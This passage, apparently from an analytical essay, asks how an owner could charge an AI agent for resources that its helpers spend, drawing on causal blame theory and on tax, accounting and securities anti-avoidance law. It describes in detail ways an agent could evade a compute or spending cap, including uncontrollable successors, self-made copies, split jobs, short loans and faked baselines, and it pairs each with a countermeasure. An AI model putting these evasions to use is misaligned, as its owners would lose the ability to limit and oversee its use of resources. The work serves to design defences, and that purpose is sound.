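Suppose A writes and publishes a program that corrects errors in scanned text. A thousand firms each use 50 compute-hours to run it on their own documents. If X covered all the computing that happens because of A, A would be charged 50,000 compute-hours against a cap of 100, and could never publish anything useful.

X covers only what people spend on A's goal, so the firms' invoices and contracts don't count. But if A's goal were to make old documents easier to read everywhere, all 50,000 hours would serve it.

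The tool might also save computing. If each firm would have used 80 hours with its old software, the publication saved 30,000 hours overall. Under the broader goal, the counterfactual charge would be minus 30,000 hours, and A could use that credit to run a successor far larger than the one in route 1. The owner should therefore count savings as zero.

A deeper problem is that almost everything A does changes what other people do later. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can affect the weather, and can delay a conception by seconds, changing who is born. They conclude that a measure of impact should include only effects the agent can predict to some extent.

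Charging an agent for too much can also leave harmful actions undercharged. Lindner and colleagues point out that when an environment reacts strongly to everyday actions, an impact penalty light enough to let the agent work may be too light to prevent real harm. An owner who charged A for every distant consequence would face the same problem, because a weight low enough to let A publish its tool would also let it start the successor with only a small charge.

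Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which are useful for many different tasks, from atypical ones. An owner could use this distinction and charge nothing for the distant effects of typical actions, such as publishing a finished page. A would then have a reason to recruit through typical actions, for example by ending every page with an appeal for help.

### Can the agent change what it is compared with?

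An agent can lower its charge by raising E[X | π_0]. Suppose that on the first of the month A schedules a letter to go out to volunteers on the tenth. If the ledger compares A's behaviour from the tenth onwards with doing nothing from the tenth onwards, the letter goes out in both cases, so the volunteers' hours cancel and A isn't charged for them. As with Armstrong's robot, the comparison starts too late.

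The remedy is the inaction baseline, which compares what happened with what would have happened if A had done nothing since its owner first switched it on. This is hard to combine with a monthly budget. If A spends January building a loyal group of volunteers, the group will count as already existing in an account that starts on 1 February. Either January's charge has to include a forecast of everything the group will do, or February's comparison has to start from before A built the group.

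Even a comparison that goes back to the start can fail if A and Z have an understanding that Z will write to the donor whenever A doesn't. The gift would then have arrived without A, so the comparison charges A nothing. A division by the Shapley value would still charge A its 2,500 dollars, because it also depends on what A would have achieved without Z.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that a method for assigning responsibility should account for an agent's ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, A can lower its degree by making its contribution redundant. If ten other agents also write to a donor who needs only one letter to be persuaded, A's degree falls from 1 to 1/11, and it pays about 455 dollars.

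Another trick is to create a problem and then claim credit for solving it. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. All three versions of the causal definition count the antidote as a cause of the survival, though there would have been no danger without the bodyguard. Similarly, A could persuade a firm to plan a wasteful 2,000-hour job on the archive, then talk it down to 500 hours and appear to have saved 1,500. The counterfactual charge handles this well as long as it compares whole policies. If A had done nothing, the firm would have spent no hours on the job, so A is charged for 500.

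A might also tamper with the evidence for the comparison. Since nobody observes E[X | π_0], A could set up a website that makes translating old letters look like a long-established hobby. The owner could guard against this with an experiment. If A wants to contact 200 people, the owner's software picks 100 at random and blocks the letters to the rest. If the people who received a letter work for 300 hours in total and the others for 60, the letters brought in about 240 hours. The estimate will be too low if the people who got letters tell the others about the archive.

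When such evidence is thin, the owner has to decide whether to risk charging A too much or too little. In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that putting a best guess of the agents' policies into the formula typically assigned an agent too much blame. They also tested a cautious method, based on the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. It gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with what is known, so it never assigns anyone too much, but it assigned less in total as the uncertainty grew. Under a cap, this method would give A a reason to use helpers whose behaviour is hard to predict. An owner who mainly wants the limit to hold would charge the highest amount consistent with the evidence, and accept that A will sometimes stop work too early.

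### Spreading the charge over many helpers

The ten letters that made A's contribution redundant are more worrying if they come from copies that A started. If each copy counts as a separate agent, A pays only 455 dollars for a gift it arranged alone. Treating A and everything it starts as one party solves this. If A had done nothing, there would have been no copies and no letters, so that party pays the full 5,000 dollars. A conserved budget has the same effect, because the copies' charges come out of A's allowance.

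Some methods also let A dilute its charge with agents that did nothing. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, divide a joint penalty among robots whose combined actions cause trouble, such as blocking a corridor with large shelves. Robot i pays

B_i = R × b_i / Σ b_j, with b_i = ½ (R* + ε + R − R_i)

where R is the joint penalty, R* is the largest possible one, R_i is the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved by itself, and ε is a tiny constant. The method works with hundreds of agents, which by their assessment the Shapley value can't do.

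The shares always add up to R, but a bystander pays too. Suppose A alone persuades the donor, eight other agents have nothing to do with it, and R and R* are both 5,000 dollars. A could have avoided the whole gift, so its b is 5,000. Each bystander could have avoided none of it, so R_i equals R and its b is 2,500. A's share is

5,000 × 5,000 / (5,000 + 8 × 2,500) = 1,000 dollars,

and the bystanders pay 500 each. Rustagi and Saisubramanian designed the formula to help cooperating robots plan around one another, where this may do little harm. In a ledger it would give agents a reason to surround themselves with idle company.

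The hardest case involves many agents that really are independent. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen at a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish, so each concludes that his own catch makes no difference. Under a but-for test, each fisherman bears almost no blame, even though together they killed off the fish.

Suppose that 100 agents with different owners all want the archive translated. A foundation will pay 5,000 dollars for it once it has received ten requests, and all 100 agents send one. Under the but-for test, no agent is charged. Under the Shapley value, each agent is charged 50 dollars, so the ledgers add up to the full 5,000. But A's owner then sees only 50 dollars in A's ledger, although the foundation spent 5,000 on A's goal.

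Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, sometimes allows the victim to recover the whole amount from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then try to recover the others' shares. A ledger could likewise charge each of the 100 agents the full 5,000 dollars. The charges would total 500,000 dollars for a gift of 5,000, but no agent would be charged less for being one of many. Charging each agent 50 dollars is better if the owner set the cap to share costs fairly, while charging each the full 5,000 is better if the cap is there to limit how much effort goes into A's goal.

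### Four ways to narrow the charge

A purely causal charge is too broad, so an owner will want a filter that leaves some effects out. Four candidates are benefit to the goal, foresight, intention and power to direct. Suppose the owner applies each one alone to everything that happens because of A:

| What happens because of A | Benefit | Foresight | Intention | Power to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
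| A successor that takes A's orders runs for 900 compute-hours | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A successor that A can no longer control runs for 900 compute-hours | Counts | Counts | Counts | Left out |
| Volunteers who received A's letter work 240 extra hours | Counts | Counts | Counts | Left out |
| Readers of A's pages join in unasked for 200 hours | Counts | Left out | Left out | Left out |
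| Firms run A's tool on their own documents for 50,000 compute-hours | Left out | Counts | Left out | Left out |

(The table assumes that A expected the firms to use the tool but didn't expect the readers to join in.)

A rule that charges A for resources that benefit the goal keeps the firms' invoices out of A's account. But it charges A for enthusiasts whom A neither asked nor expected to help, including any whom an opponent sends to use up the budget. It also misses resources that A collects for later use, because they haven't yet served the goal.

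Power to direct is the easiest of the four to check, since an owner can look for passwords, contracts and channels of command. It also produces the worst evasions because, as under the attainable utility penalty, A has a reason to give up control of its successor, which leaves the owner with a program that nobody can stop.

Charging an agent for what it foresees fits well with charging it the expected amount. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because none of them knows who has it. Likewise, if A expects one of ten letters to bring in 300 hours but doesn't know which, A is charged 30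 hours when it sends each letter.

If an agent is charged only for the help it foresees, it can lower the charge by predicting less. An agent that never asks how many people will answer its letter expects no help, so it is charged nothing. Lindner and colleagues observed the opposite problem with impact penalties, because the better an agent predicts the consequences of its actions, the more reason it has to do nothing. They advise against solving this by making agents worse at prediction.

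Chockler and Halpern suggest a better answer with their example of a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known. An owner could use an independent model's forecast instead of A's own. The errors would then be the forecaster's, and A would be charged too much for letters that turned out less persuasive than forecast.

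Intention seems to give the best answers in the table, because it counts the successors and the volunteers and leaves out the readers and the firms. It is also the hardest to establish, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately left it out of their definitions. Kenton and colleagues test for it by checking whether A would have acted differently if the help hadn't served its goal, but this requires experiments on A or a good model of how A chooses. The test can also miss a purpose when an act has two. If A hoped a page would attract volunteers but would have published it anyway, the test leaves out the volunteers' hours. A system that training has shaped to call on outside help may have no intention for the test to find.

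Requiring both benefit and foresight charges A for the same items in the table as intention does, without anyone having to judge A's motives. The readers are excluded because A couldn't have expected them, and the firms because their work doesn't serve the goal. The combined test differs from intention when A foresees help that it doesn't seek. If A's earlier pages have regularly drawn in 200 hours of readers' work, the next 200 are charged to A, even though it would have published the page anyway. An owner who wants good translations might consider this a penalty for quality, but one who wants to limit the effort behind A's goal has reason to charge those hours, since A can now count on the readers almost as surely as on its own compute-hours.

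## How does the law attribute to one party what another holds?

A causal charge depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Lawmakers often avoid that estimate. They choose a relationship that an official can check, such as a marriage or a shareholding, and add the two parties' holdings together wherever they find it. Nobody has to prove what either party intended. (Courts also have broader doctrines about the purpose of an arrangement, for cases that no such rule covers.)

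### A daughter's shares

Suppose a father and daughter each own half of a company, and the company buys back all his shares. US tax law treats the payment as the price of the shares if his stake has really fallen far enough. Otherwise it usually treats the payment as a dividend, which has often meant more tax. The father no longer owns any shares on paper, but if his daughter does as he tells her, he still runs the company and also has the cash it paid him.

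Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Constructive ownership of stock*, which is section 318 of the code, a person counts as owning the shares of a spouse, children, grandchildren and parents. The father therefore still owns 100 per cent after the sale. (Another section lets him set the family rule aside if, among other conditions, he keeps no role in the company except as a lender for ten years.)

Before Congress adopted these rules in 1954, courts ignored relatives' shares unless the relatives were "dummy stockholders". The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the change in *Levin v. CIR* (1967). In a family company, informal influence over relatives mattered more than votes, but it was often impossible to prove. The rules remove the need for proof by counting a relative's shares whether or not the relative does what the shareholder wants.

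Under section 318, someone who owns at least 50 per cent of a company by value also counts as owning the same proportion of the shares that the company holds. If the company holds 1,000 shares, a person with 60 per cent of it counts as owning 600 of them, and a person with 49 per cent counts as owning none. The company counts as owning all the shares that a shareholder with at least 50 per cent owns, not just a proportion. Anyone with an option to buy shares counts as owning them.

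Such chains need a limit, or ownership could be attributed from one person to the next indefinitely. The Treasury's regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Constructive ownership of stock; introduction*, count a share only once for any one person, by whichever route gives that person the largest total. In an example from the regulations, also reproduced by FindLaw, a father and his two sons each own a third of a company. Each son is treated as owning his father's third but not his brother's, because shares attributed to the father from one son are not attributed again to the other. Each son is therefore treated as owning two thirds of the company, and the father as owning all of it.

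Those three holdings add up to 233 per cent of the company. The total can exceed 100 per cent because section 318 is about how much of the company each person may be able to influence, and several people can influence the same shares. Such a total would be absurd if the aim were to share out a cost, as the Shapley value does for a donor's gift.

The family rule doesn't count a brother's shares, so a taxpayer can leave shares with a brother and stay below a limit. A separate rule in the same code, which OpenJurist's *26 USC 544* reproduces, does include brothers and sisters, but only for deciding whether a company is a "personal holding company".

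### Enron and the test of control

A parent company publishes consolidated accounts, which add the assets and debts of the companies it controls to its own. For a long time the main test of control was a majority of the votes. A company could therefore keep debt out of its consolidated accounts by setting up an entity in which it held few votes and borrowing through it.

Enron, a US energy company, did this on a large scale. Under US practice at the time, it could leave such a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if an outsider controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets. With 3 million dollars of outside money, an entity could carry 97 million dollars of debt that Enron's accounts didn't show. The outsiders' real stake in one entity, Chewco, turned out to be below 3 per cent. Enron added Chewco back to its accounts in November 2001 and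 filed for bankruptcy the next month.

In January 2003 the US accounting standard-setter changed the test for such entities. Whoever stood to bear most of the expected losses, or receive most of the expected gains, now had to consolidate the entity, regardless of who held the votes. The international standard-setter had taken up the subject in April 2002, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS 10 — Consolidated Financial Statements*, but didn't issue its new standard until 2011. In another round of avoidance before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used technicalities in an earlier international rule to keep entities off their balance sheets, according to Pedamallu's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*, a training firm's article.

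The new standard, IFRS's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), has no percentage to stay below. An investor controls an entity if and only if it has all of these:

- **Power.** It has existing rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the entity's returns, whether or not it has used them.
- **Variable returns.** What it gets from the entity depends on how the entity performs.
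- **A link.** It can use its power to change what it gets.

The standard considers practical control as well as formal rights. An investor that can in practice choose an entity's managers may have power even without a contractual right to choose them. If the investor delegates its decisions to someone who acts on its behalf, those decisions still count as its own. Because the standard is this flexible, somebody has to judge each case.

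The text itself leaves a gap when two investors can direct an entity only by acting together. Neither controls it, so neither consolidates it. Each records only its own interest, under other standards.

### Shareholders who act together

In the United States, anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares has to disclose it. Without a further rule, three allies could buy 4 per cent each and disclose nothing. Section 13(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act therefore treats people who act as a group to buy, hold or sell a company's shares as a single person, so the three allies would count as one owner of 12 per cent. A related rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of beneficial owner* (2010), counts as an owner anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares. That power can come through "any contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship,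 or otherwise".

The British threshold is higher, and reaching it can be more expensive. People acting in concert who together reach 30 per cent of a company may have to make a cash offer to all the other shareholders, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Takeover Panel extends concert party rules to funds and their investors*. The definition in the Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of "acting in concert" and related matters* (2022) covers people who co-operate to gain or consolidate control under an agreement or understanding, "whether formal or informal".

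Informal understandings are hard to prove, so the code presumes them in some relationships. Close relatives are presumed to act in concert unless they show otherwise, and so are a company and its directors. The presumption also covers companies linked by a large enough shareholding. The Panel raised that threshold from 20 to 30 per cent in February 2023 to match its definition of control, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys explains.

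In a chain of companies, the Panel treats voting shares differently from shares that carry only a right to profits. Suppose an investor holds 40 per cent of one company, which holds 40 per cent of another. If the shares carry votes, the Panel treats control as passing undiminished down the chain and presumes that the investor acts in concert with the company at the bottom. If they carry only a right to profits, the investor's indirect interest is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, which is too small for the presumption to apply.

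A trader can also gain from a rising share price without holding any shares by buying a derivative, which is a contract whose value follows that price. The Panel counts the derivative as an interest in the shares. But if a client gives an independent fund manager complete discretion over shares, the code treats the manager, not the client, as having the interest.

### Accounts that one trader directs

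The closest legal match to a resource cap is the position limit, which caps how many futures contracts a trader may hold in a commodity. If each account were counted separately, a trader could hold ten times the limit by opening ten accounts. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, adopted a rule in December 2016 that requires traders to add together the positions in every account whose trading they control or in which they have a stake of 10 per cent or more. People who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one person.

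Unlike section 318, this rule does not attribute holdings in proportion to the stake. A 10 per cent stake in a firm with 1,000 contracts adds all 1,000 to the owner's total, while a 9 per cent stake adds none. An owner can avoid this by showing that it and the firm are independent. Neither may know the other's trading decisions, they must use separately developed trading systems, and they can't share the employees who control the trading. The owner must also file a notice in which a senior officer certifies that these conditions are met. According to a CFTC letter, an owner who can in effect control the other firm, or who routinely has access to relevant information about it, counts as aware of what it does, even if the owner chooses not to look.

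These exemptions don't apply when someone holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies". As written, this rule applies regardless of motive, but the regulator's staff have promised not to enforce it in full. The National Law Review reports that, under relief extended in 2019, the rule applies only to people who hold the accounts in a deliberate attempt to get round the limits. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports a further extension in 2025.

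### How the EU counts training compute

The European Union already has an attribution rule for AI. Its AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers have two weeks to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold or they expect it to. If only the final training run counted, a developer could move work out of it, for example by having another model write the training text.

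The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that, as a general rule, developers should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (text or images made by a model), unless the data are public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

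Counting the compute used to generate discarded samples can push a model over the threshold. Suppose the training run takes 9 × 10^24 operations and generating the synthetic data takes another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the developer kept a tenth of the samples and only those counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, below the threshold.

The developer could still get under the threshold by publishing the samples, which would cut the total to 9 × 10^24. Compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, since it may be impossible to tell such data from anything else on the internet. The count also excludes the training of a parent model from which a smaller one learns, and failed experiments that taught only the researchers something. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have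 used 1.04 × 10^25.

The treatment of discarded work is the useful part for the archive. If A's successor translates every page ten times and keeps the best version, all ten attempts should count. Excluding parent models also makes sense there, for the same reason that the years of work behind a dictionary A buys shouldn't count against A's limit.

### Which relations would agents have?

Each legal relationship has a rough equivalent between an agent and its helper:

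| In law | Between A and a helper | What the owner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A started the helper or supplied what it runs on | Launch records and payments |
| Power to direct | A can instruct, change or stop it | Passwords and message channels |
| Benefit | Its work serves A's goal | Where the translated pages end up |
| Agreement | They have settled who does what, openly or tacitly | Messages, where they exist |
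| Family | It is a copy of A or descends from one | The model's parameters |

Ownership is the most familiar of these but a poor guide for helpers, because the owner learns more from where a helper's output goes than from who paid for its input. In route 1, A supplied only 10 of the 910 compute-hours, about 1.1 per cent, and outside credits paid for the rest. Any of the ownership thresholds above would therefore leave the successor out. But all of the successor's pages go to the archive, so a rule based on benefit would put its share at 100 per cent.

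The family rule suits copies better than people, because an exact copy of A with the same instructions will probably act much as A would, whereas a daughter may defy her father. The CFTC's conditions for independence would be hard for copies to meet, since two instances of one model don't have separately developed systems even if they never communicate.

The rules on concerted action would cover the sharing among agents in OpenAI's July incident. An owner who treated those agents as one party could limit the total resources they used on any one task, which a conserved budget can't do.

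Any such rule for agents also needs a limit on chains of attribution, like the one Congress added to section 318 in 1964. Until then, one shareholder's shares could be attributed to a company and from the company to another shareholder, which lawyers called sidewise attribution. Suppose A and an unrelated agent Z use the same translation service. If Z's compute counted as the service's, and the service's as A's, compute used on documents A had never seen would count against A's limit.

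### The accounting test on three routes

To apply IFRS 10 to the archive, treat the helper as the entity and the translated pages as A's return.

In route 1, the return varies because A gets more pages if the successor works well. If the successor also takes A's orders, A can use those orders to get more pages. All three conditions then hold, and A's ledger has to include all 900 hours, for a total of 910.

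The difficult case is a successor that A can no longer reach. Under IFRS 10, neither helping to design an entity nor having a large interest in its success is enough for control. But if an entity runs on a fixed course until some event occurs, power belongs to whoever will make the decisions at that point, even if the event has never occurred. Suppose the program stops at any page it can't read and waits for someone with a password. A has power over the program from the start if it holds the password or has given it to a hired person who acts on its behalf. A program that leaves no decision to anyone would seem to have no controller, so its 900 hours would stay off the ledger. The hours would also stay off if A and Z each held half the password, because neither could direct the program alone.

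In route 2, A pays another agent's operator 500 dollars and receives pages that may be good or bad. The operator decides which machines to use, which jobs to take and what to charge, so A has no power over the business and records only the 500 dollars. That is right for an ordinary customer, but it leaves out the 400 compute-hours that the operator uses. A might be treated differently if the operator worked only for A, depended on A's money and did whatever A asked. IFRS 10 treats the first two as signs of a special relationship, and the third comes close to power.

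Route 4 fits the test least well. A tells the hired translators what to do and benefits from their work, but a company records its staff's wages and doesn't consolidate the staff themselves, so A would record 600 dollars and none of the 40 hours. The test is more useful when a worker holds something for A. If a hired person rents a computer and runs it on A's instructions, the computer counts as A's, even though the person's name is on the bill.

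The unreachable successor is the serious failure because A can arrange it deliberately. The American rule of 2003 would have covered this case, since A receives all of the gains. To exclude enthusiasts who help A uninvited, an owner could count helpers' resources against A's limit only if A set up or recruited the helpers and they work mainly for its goal, whether or not A can still give them orders.

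### What lawyers can look up

All of these legal rules depend on records, which let officials find out who somebody's daughter is or who owns half of a company. No such record exists for a copy of A, and A can start one in seconds under any name. The owner might compare the copy's parameters with A's if the owner can see them, but some retraining could make the match less obvious. A language model that A rents from another company isn't related to A, though it can do the same work.

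The law also relies on disclosure, and it can't rely on software for this in the same way. The futures rule depends on a senior officer to certify that two firms are independent, and the EU depends on developers to estimate their own compute. Both have reason to be careful because regulators can punish them. The European Commission can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A fine won't deter an AI agent unless its goal gives it a reason to avoid one. This is a good argument for putting the legal duty on the agent's owner, who can be identified and has something to lose.

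Many helpers also don't know whom they work for. A worker who photographs a page for an anonymous client has no understanding with A, so a rule about acting in concert wouldn't cover that worker. Section 318 avoids this problem because it counts a son's shares as his father's even if the two haven't spoken for years. An owner who expects A to use unknowing helpers should rely on relations that don't depend on the helper's knowledge, such as who posted the task and where the photograph went. The owner still has to trace the task back to A, which a few intermediaries can make difficult.

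Thresholds cause trouble in law and would cause more here. Each one gives people a reason to stop just below it, at 49 per cent of a company, 29 per cent of its votes or 9 per cent of a trading firm. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a threshold of this kind in the EU, where people who modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

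People need lawyers and time to arrange many small stakes, while an agent could do it with a short script. Suppose a ledger counts helpers' work against A only if they spend at least half their time on the archive. Twenty programs that each run for 100 compute-hours and spend 49 of them on the archive would do 980 hours of work, and none of it would count against A. Section 318 avoids this problem for partnerships by attributing to each partner a proportionate share of the partnership's holdings, with no minimum. If the ledger did the same, all 980 hours would count against A, but the owner would have to measure every helper's share, down to a volunteer's quarter of an hour.

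## How does the law deal with avoidance that no specific rule foresaw?

Nobody can list every arrangement in advance, so tax law also relies on standards. The result under a rule depends on facts that an official can look up, such as a 50 per cent shareholding, whereas a standard requires a judge to decide afterwards whether an arrangement was the kind the lawmakers had in mind. Most anti-avoidance rules, which disregard an arrangement that meets the letter of a limit but defeats its purpose, are standards despite their name.

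### A company that existed for six days

The classic American example is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company called United Mortgage, which held 1,000 valuable shares in a second company, Monitor. If United had sold the shares and paid her the proceeds, it would have owed tax on the profit and she would have owed more on the dividend. She did this instead:

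1. On 18 September 1928 she had a new company, Averill, set up.
2. Three days later, United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to her.
3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Gregory subtracted from the sale price the $57,325.45 of her original investment that she assigned to these shares, and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax commissioner wanted to tax the whole sale price as a dividend.

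Under the Revenue Act of 1928, shareholders owed no tax on shares they received as part of a "reorganization". The definition included a transfer of part of a company's assets to another company, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United had transferred part of its assets to Averill, and United's only shareholder owned all of Averill, so the plan met every element of the definition. The Board of Tax Appeals accepted the plan, reasoning that the steps were real, so their purpose was irrelevant, and that a statute this detailed left little room for inference.

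Judge Learned Hand (1934), in *Helvering v. Gregory*, reversed that decision on appeal. He agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, but he thought a sentence could mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". He cited committee reports to show that Congress had written the exemption for people who rearrange a business for business reasons. Hand accepted that Averill was a real company and really owned the shares, but he held that creating it wasn't a reorganization.

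The Supreme Court agreed. It set Gregory's motive aside and looked at what had happened. Averill had transferred one block of shares, done no other business and closed. An owner could likewise judge an agent from its records, without having to find out what it intended.

### Joining the steps of one plan

Courts also use the step transaction doctrine, under which they treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. They have three tests for when steps belong together:

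- **Binding commitment.** When the taxpayer took the first step, was there already a legal obligation to take the later ones?
- **Mutual interdependence.** Would the early steps have been pointless without the later ones?
- **End result.** Did the taxpayer plan all the steps from the start to reach one outcome?

Applied to an agent, the rule would count all the steps of one plan as one use of the resource. In route 1 of the archive example, A spends 10 compute-hours starting a successor that runs for 900 more. Those 10 hours would be wasted if the successor never ran, and A planned the run from the start, so the steps count as one use under both the second and third tests, and A has used 910 compute-hours.

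The binding commitment test is easier to escape. The nearest software equivalent of a binding commitment is a program that nobody can stop once it has started. If A can cancel the program, or the program waits for a volunteer to press a key, the run isn't yet settled when A takes the first step. An owner should therefore use one of the other two tests.

In route 3, A borrows 5,000 dollars, spends it on the job and repays it after the month has closed. All three tests treat these steps as one transaction, because the loan contract obliges A to repay. A has in effect bought 5,000 dollars' worth of work and paid late, so the ledger should charge it 5,000 dollars in the month of the purchase. But a rule that subtracts debts from cash closes the same loophole without anyone having to decide which steps belong together. A standard is worth the extra judgment it requires only where no such rule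 is available.

### The economic substance test

In 2010 the US Congress wrote another of the courts' doctrines into section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

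If the transaction fails, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit and owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent without adequate disclosure. Good faith is generally no defence, as *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) explains. The taxpayer must make the disclosure with the tax return and can't wait until an audit begins, according to *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (Tax Controversy 360, 2025).

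In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit applied this test to a loophole created by an attribution rule. Under a 2017 act, a foreign company could count as American-controlled because the law attributed its shares to an American owner. But the tax on its earnings applied only if it had an actual American shareholder on the last day of the year.

Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, began planning to use this mismatch in June 2018. The first three steps of its plan created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper inside a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth step, an affiliate sold its stake in the subsidiary to the group's British parent three days before the end of the year. Because of those earnings, Liberty Global could treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all of it.

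The Treasury issued a retroactive regulation to close the gap, but the trial judge held it invalid because the Treasury hadn't asked for public comment first. On appeal, the government didn't dispute that the plan complied with the mechanics of the code. But Liberty Global had admitted that the first three steps didn't meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. The appeals court applied the general standard and ruled against the company by two votes to one, denying it the refund of nearly 110 million dollars it had sued for.

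For an agent, the equivalent rule would ignore any transfer whose only purpose is to free up budget. Suppose A's account starts the month with 5,000 dollars, of which A may spend 1,000. A spends 3,000, borrows 2,000 on the last day and repays it the next morning. At the end of the month, the account is down only 1,000 dollars. The loan changed nothing except the month-end balance, so the owner should ignore it and count the full 3,000 against A's limit.

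But route 1 would pass the same test. The successor translates 9,000 of the archive's 10,000 pages, which is a meaningful change, and getting them translated is a substantial purpose. Route 3 passes for the same reason, since A uses the borrowed money to buy real work. Tax shelters often do nothing except reduce tax, because that is all their users want. An agent that evades a resource cap is usually trying to get work done, so a test for transactions that lack substance misses the most important cases.

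The approach in *Gregory* suits route 1 better. The judge would ask whether the owner meant to permit this kind of thing, and would need to know whether the compute cap was there to control bills or to limit how much computing goes towards A's goal. Hand had committee reports to consult, and an owner could leave a similar record by writing down the purpose of each limit.

### A plan that nobody could reasonably defend

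The United Kingdom has had a general anti-abuse rule since the Finance Act 2013. It applies to abusive arrangements for which a tax advantage was a main purpose. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the relevant tax provisions. British lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even when a judge thinks an arrangement is unreasonable, the rule doesn't apply if a reasonable person could disagree.

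This protects taxpayers in doubtful cases. The tax authority has to prove that an arrangement is abusive, and an independent advisory panel gives an opinion that a court must take into account. Since 2016, taxpayers have also faced a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax advantage that the authority cancels.

Route 3 might pass this test, because buying on credit is ordinary and an owner who dislikes it can forbid it. Route 1 is harder to defend when the owner has said that the cap limits all computing on the archive.

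A crude automated version would approve a plan if any one of several reviewers could defend it. Suppose there are five reviewers, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad plan. The chance that at least one approves it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

so A would get a bad plan through about two times in three. The British test assumes that taxpayers can't cheaply produce hundreds of variants until somebody reasonable approves one, and an agent can. An owner would do better to require most of the reviewers to approve.

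### Splitting a payment to avoid a report

American banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars. Someone with 50,000 dollars could try to avoid the report by making six smaller deposits. But banks must add together cash deposits they know were made by or for the same person on the same business day. Breaking up transactions to evade the report is also a crime, called structuring, even if the money is legal.

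The need to prove purpose has caused trouble for prosecutors. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino 160,000 dollars and tried to pay 100,000 of it in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report this, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than 10,000 dollars each. In 1994 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that avoiding the report this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that a defendant meant to evade the report, because otherwise a shopkeeper who banks 9,000 dollars of takings every evening would be a criminal.

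If A had to get approval for any outside job of more than 100 compute-hours, it could divide the successor's 900 hours into ten jobs of 90. If loans over 1,000 dollars also required approval, A could take ten of 500 dollars. The owner should copy both American measures by adding together all the jobs or loans that serve one task and forbidding A to divide anything in order to stay below a threshold. Adding them together catches most splits, and the owner doesn't have to establish why A made them. The ban covers splits that the addition misses, such as jobs spread over several accounts or months.

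| Doctrine | Rule for an agent | Route 1 (successor) | Route 3 (loan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step transaction | Join steps that form one plan | Charges 910 compute-hours | Charges 5,000 dollars in the month of the purchase |
| Economic substance | Ignore transfers whose only purpose is to free up budget | Misses it, because the work is real | Misses it, unless the loan only improves the closing balance |
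| Double reasonableness | Reject plans that nobody could reasonably defend | Rejects it if the cap was meant to limit all computing | Probably allows it |
| Structuring | Forbid splitting to stay below a threshold | Catches ten jobs of 90 hours | Catches ten loans of 500 dollars |

### Deterrence against certainty

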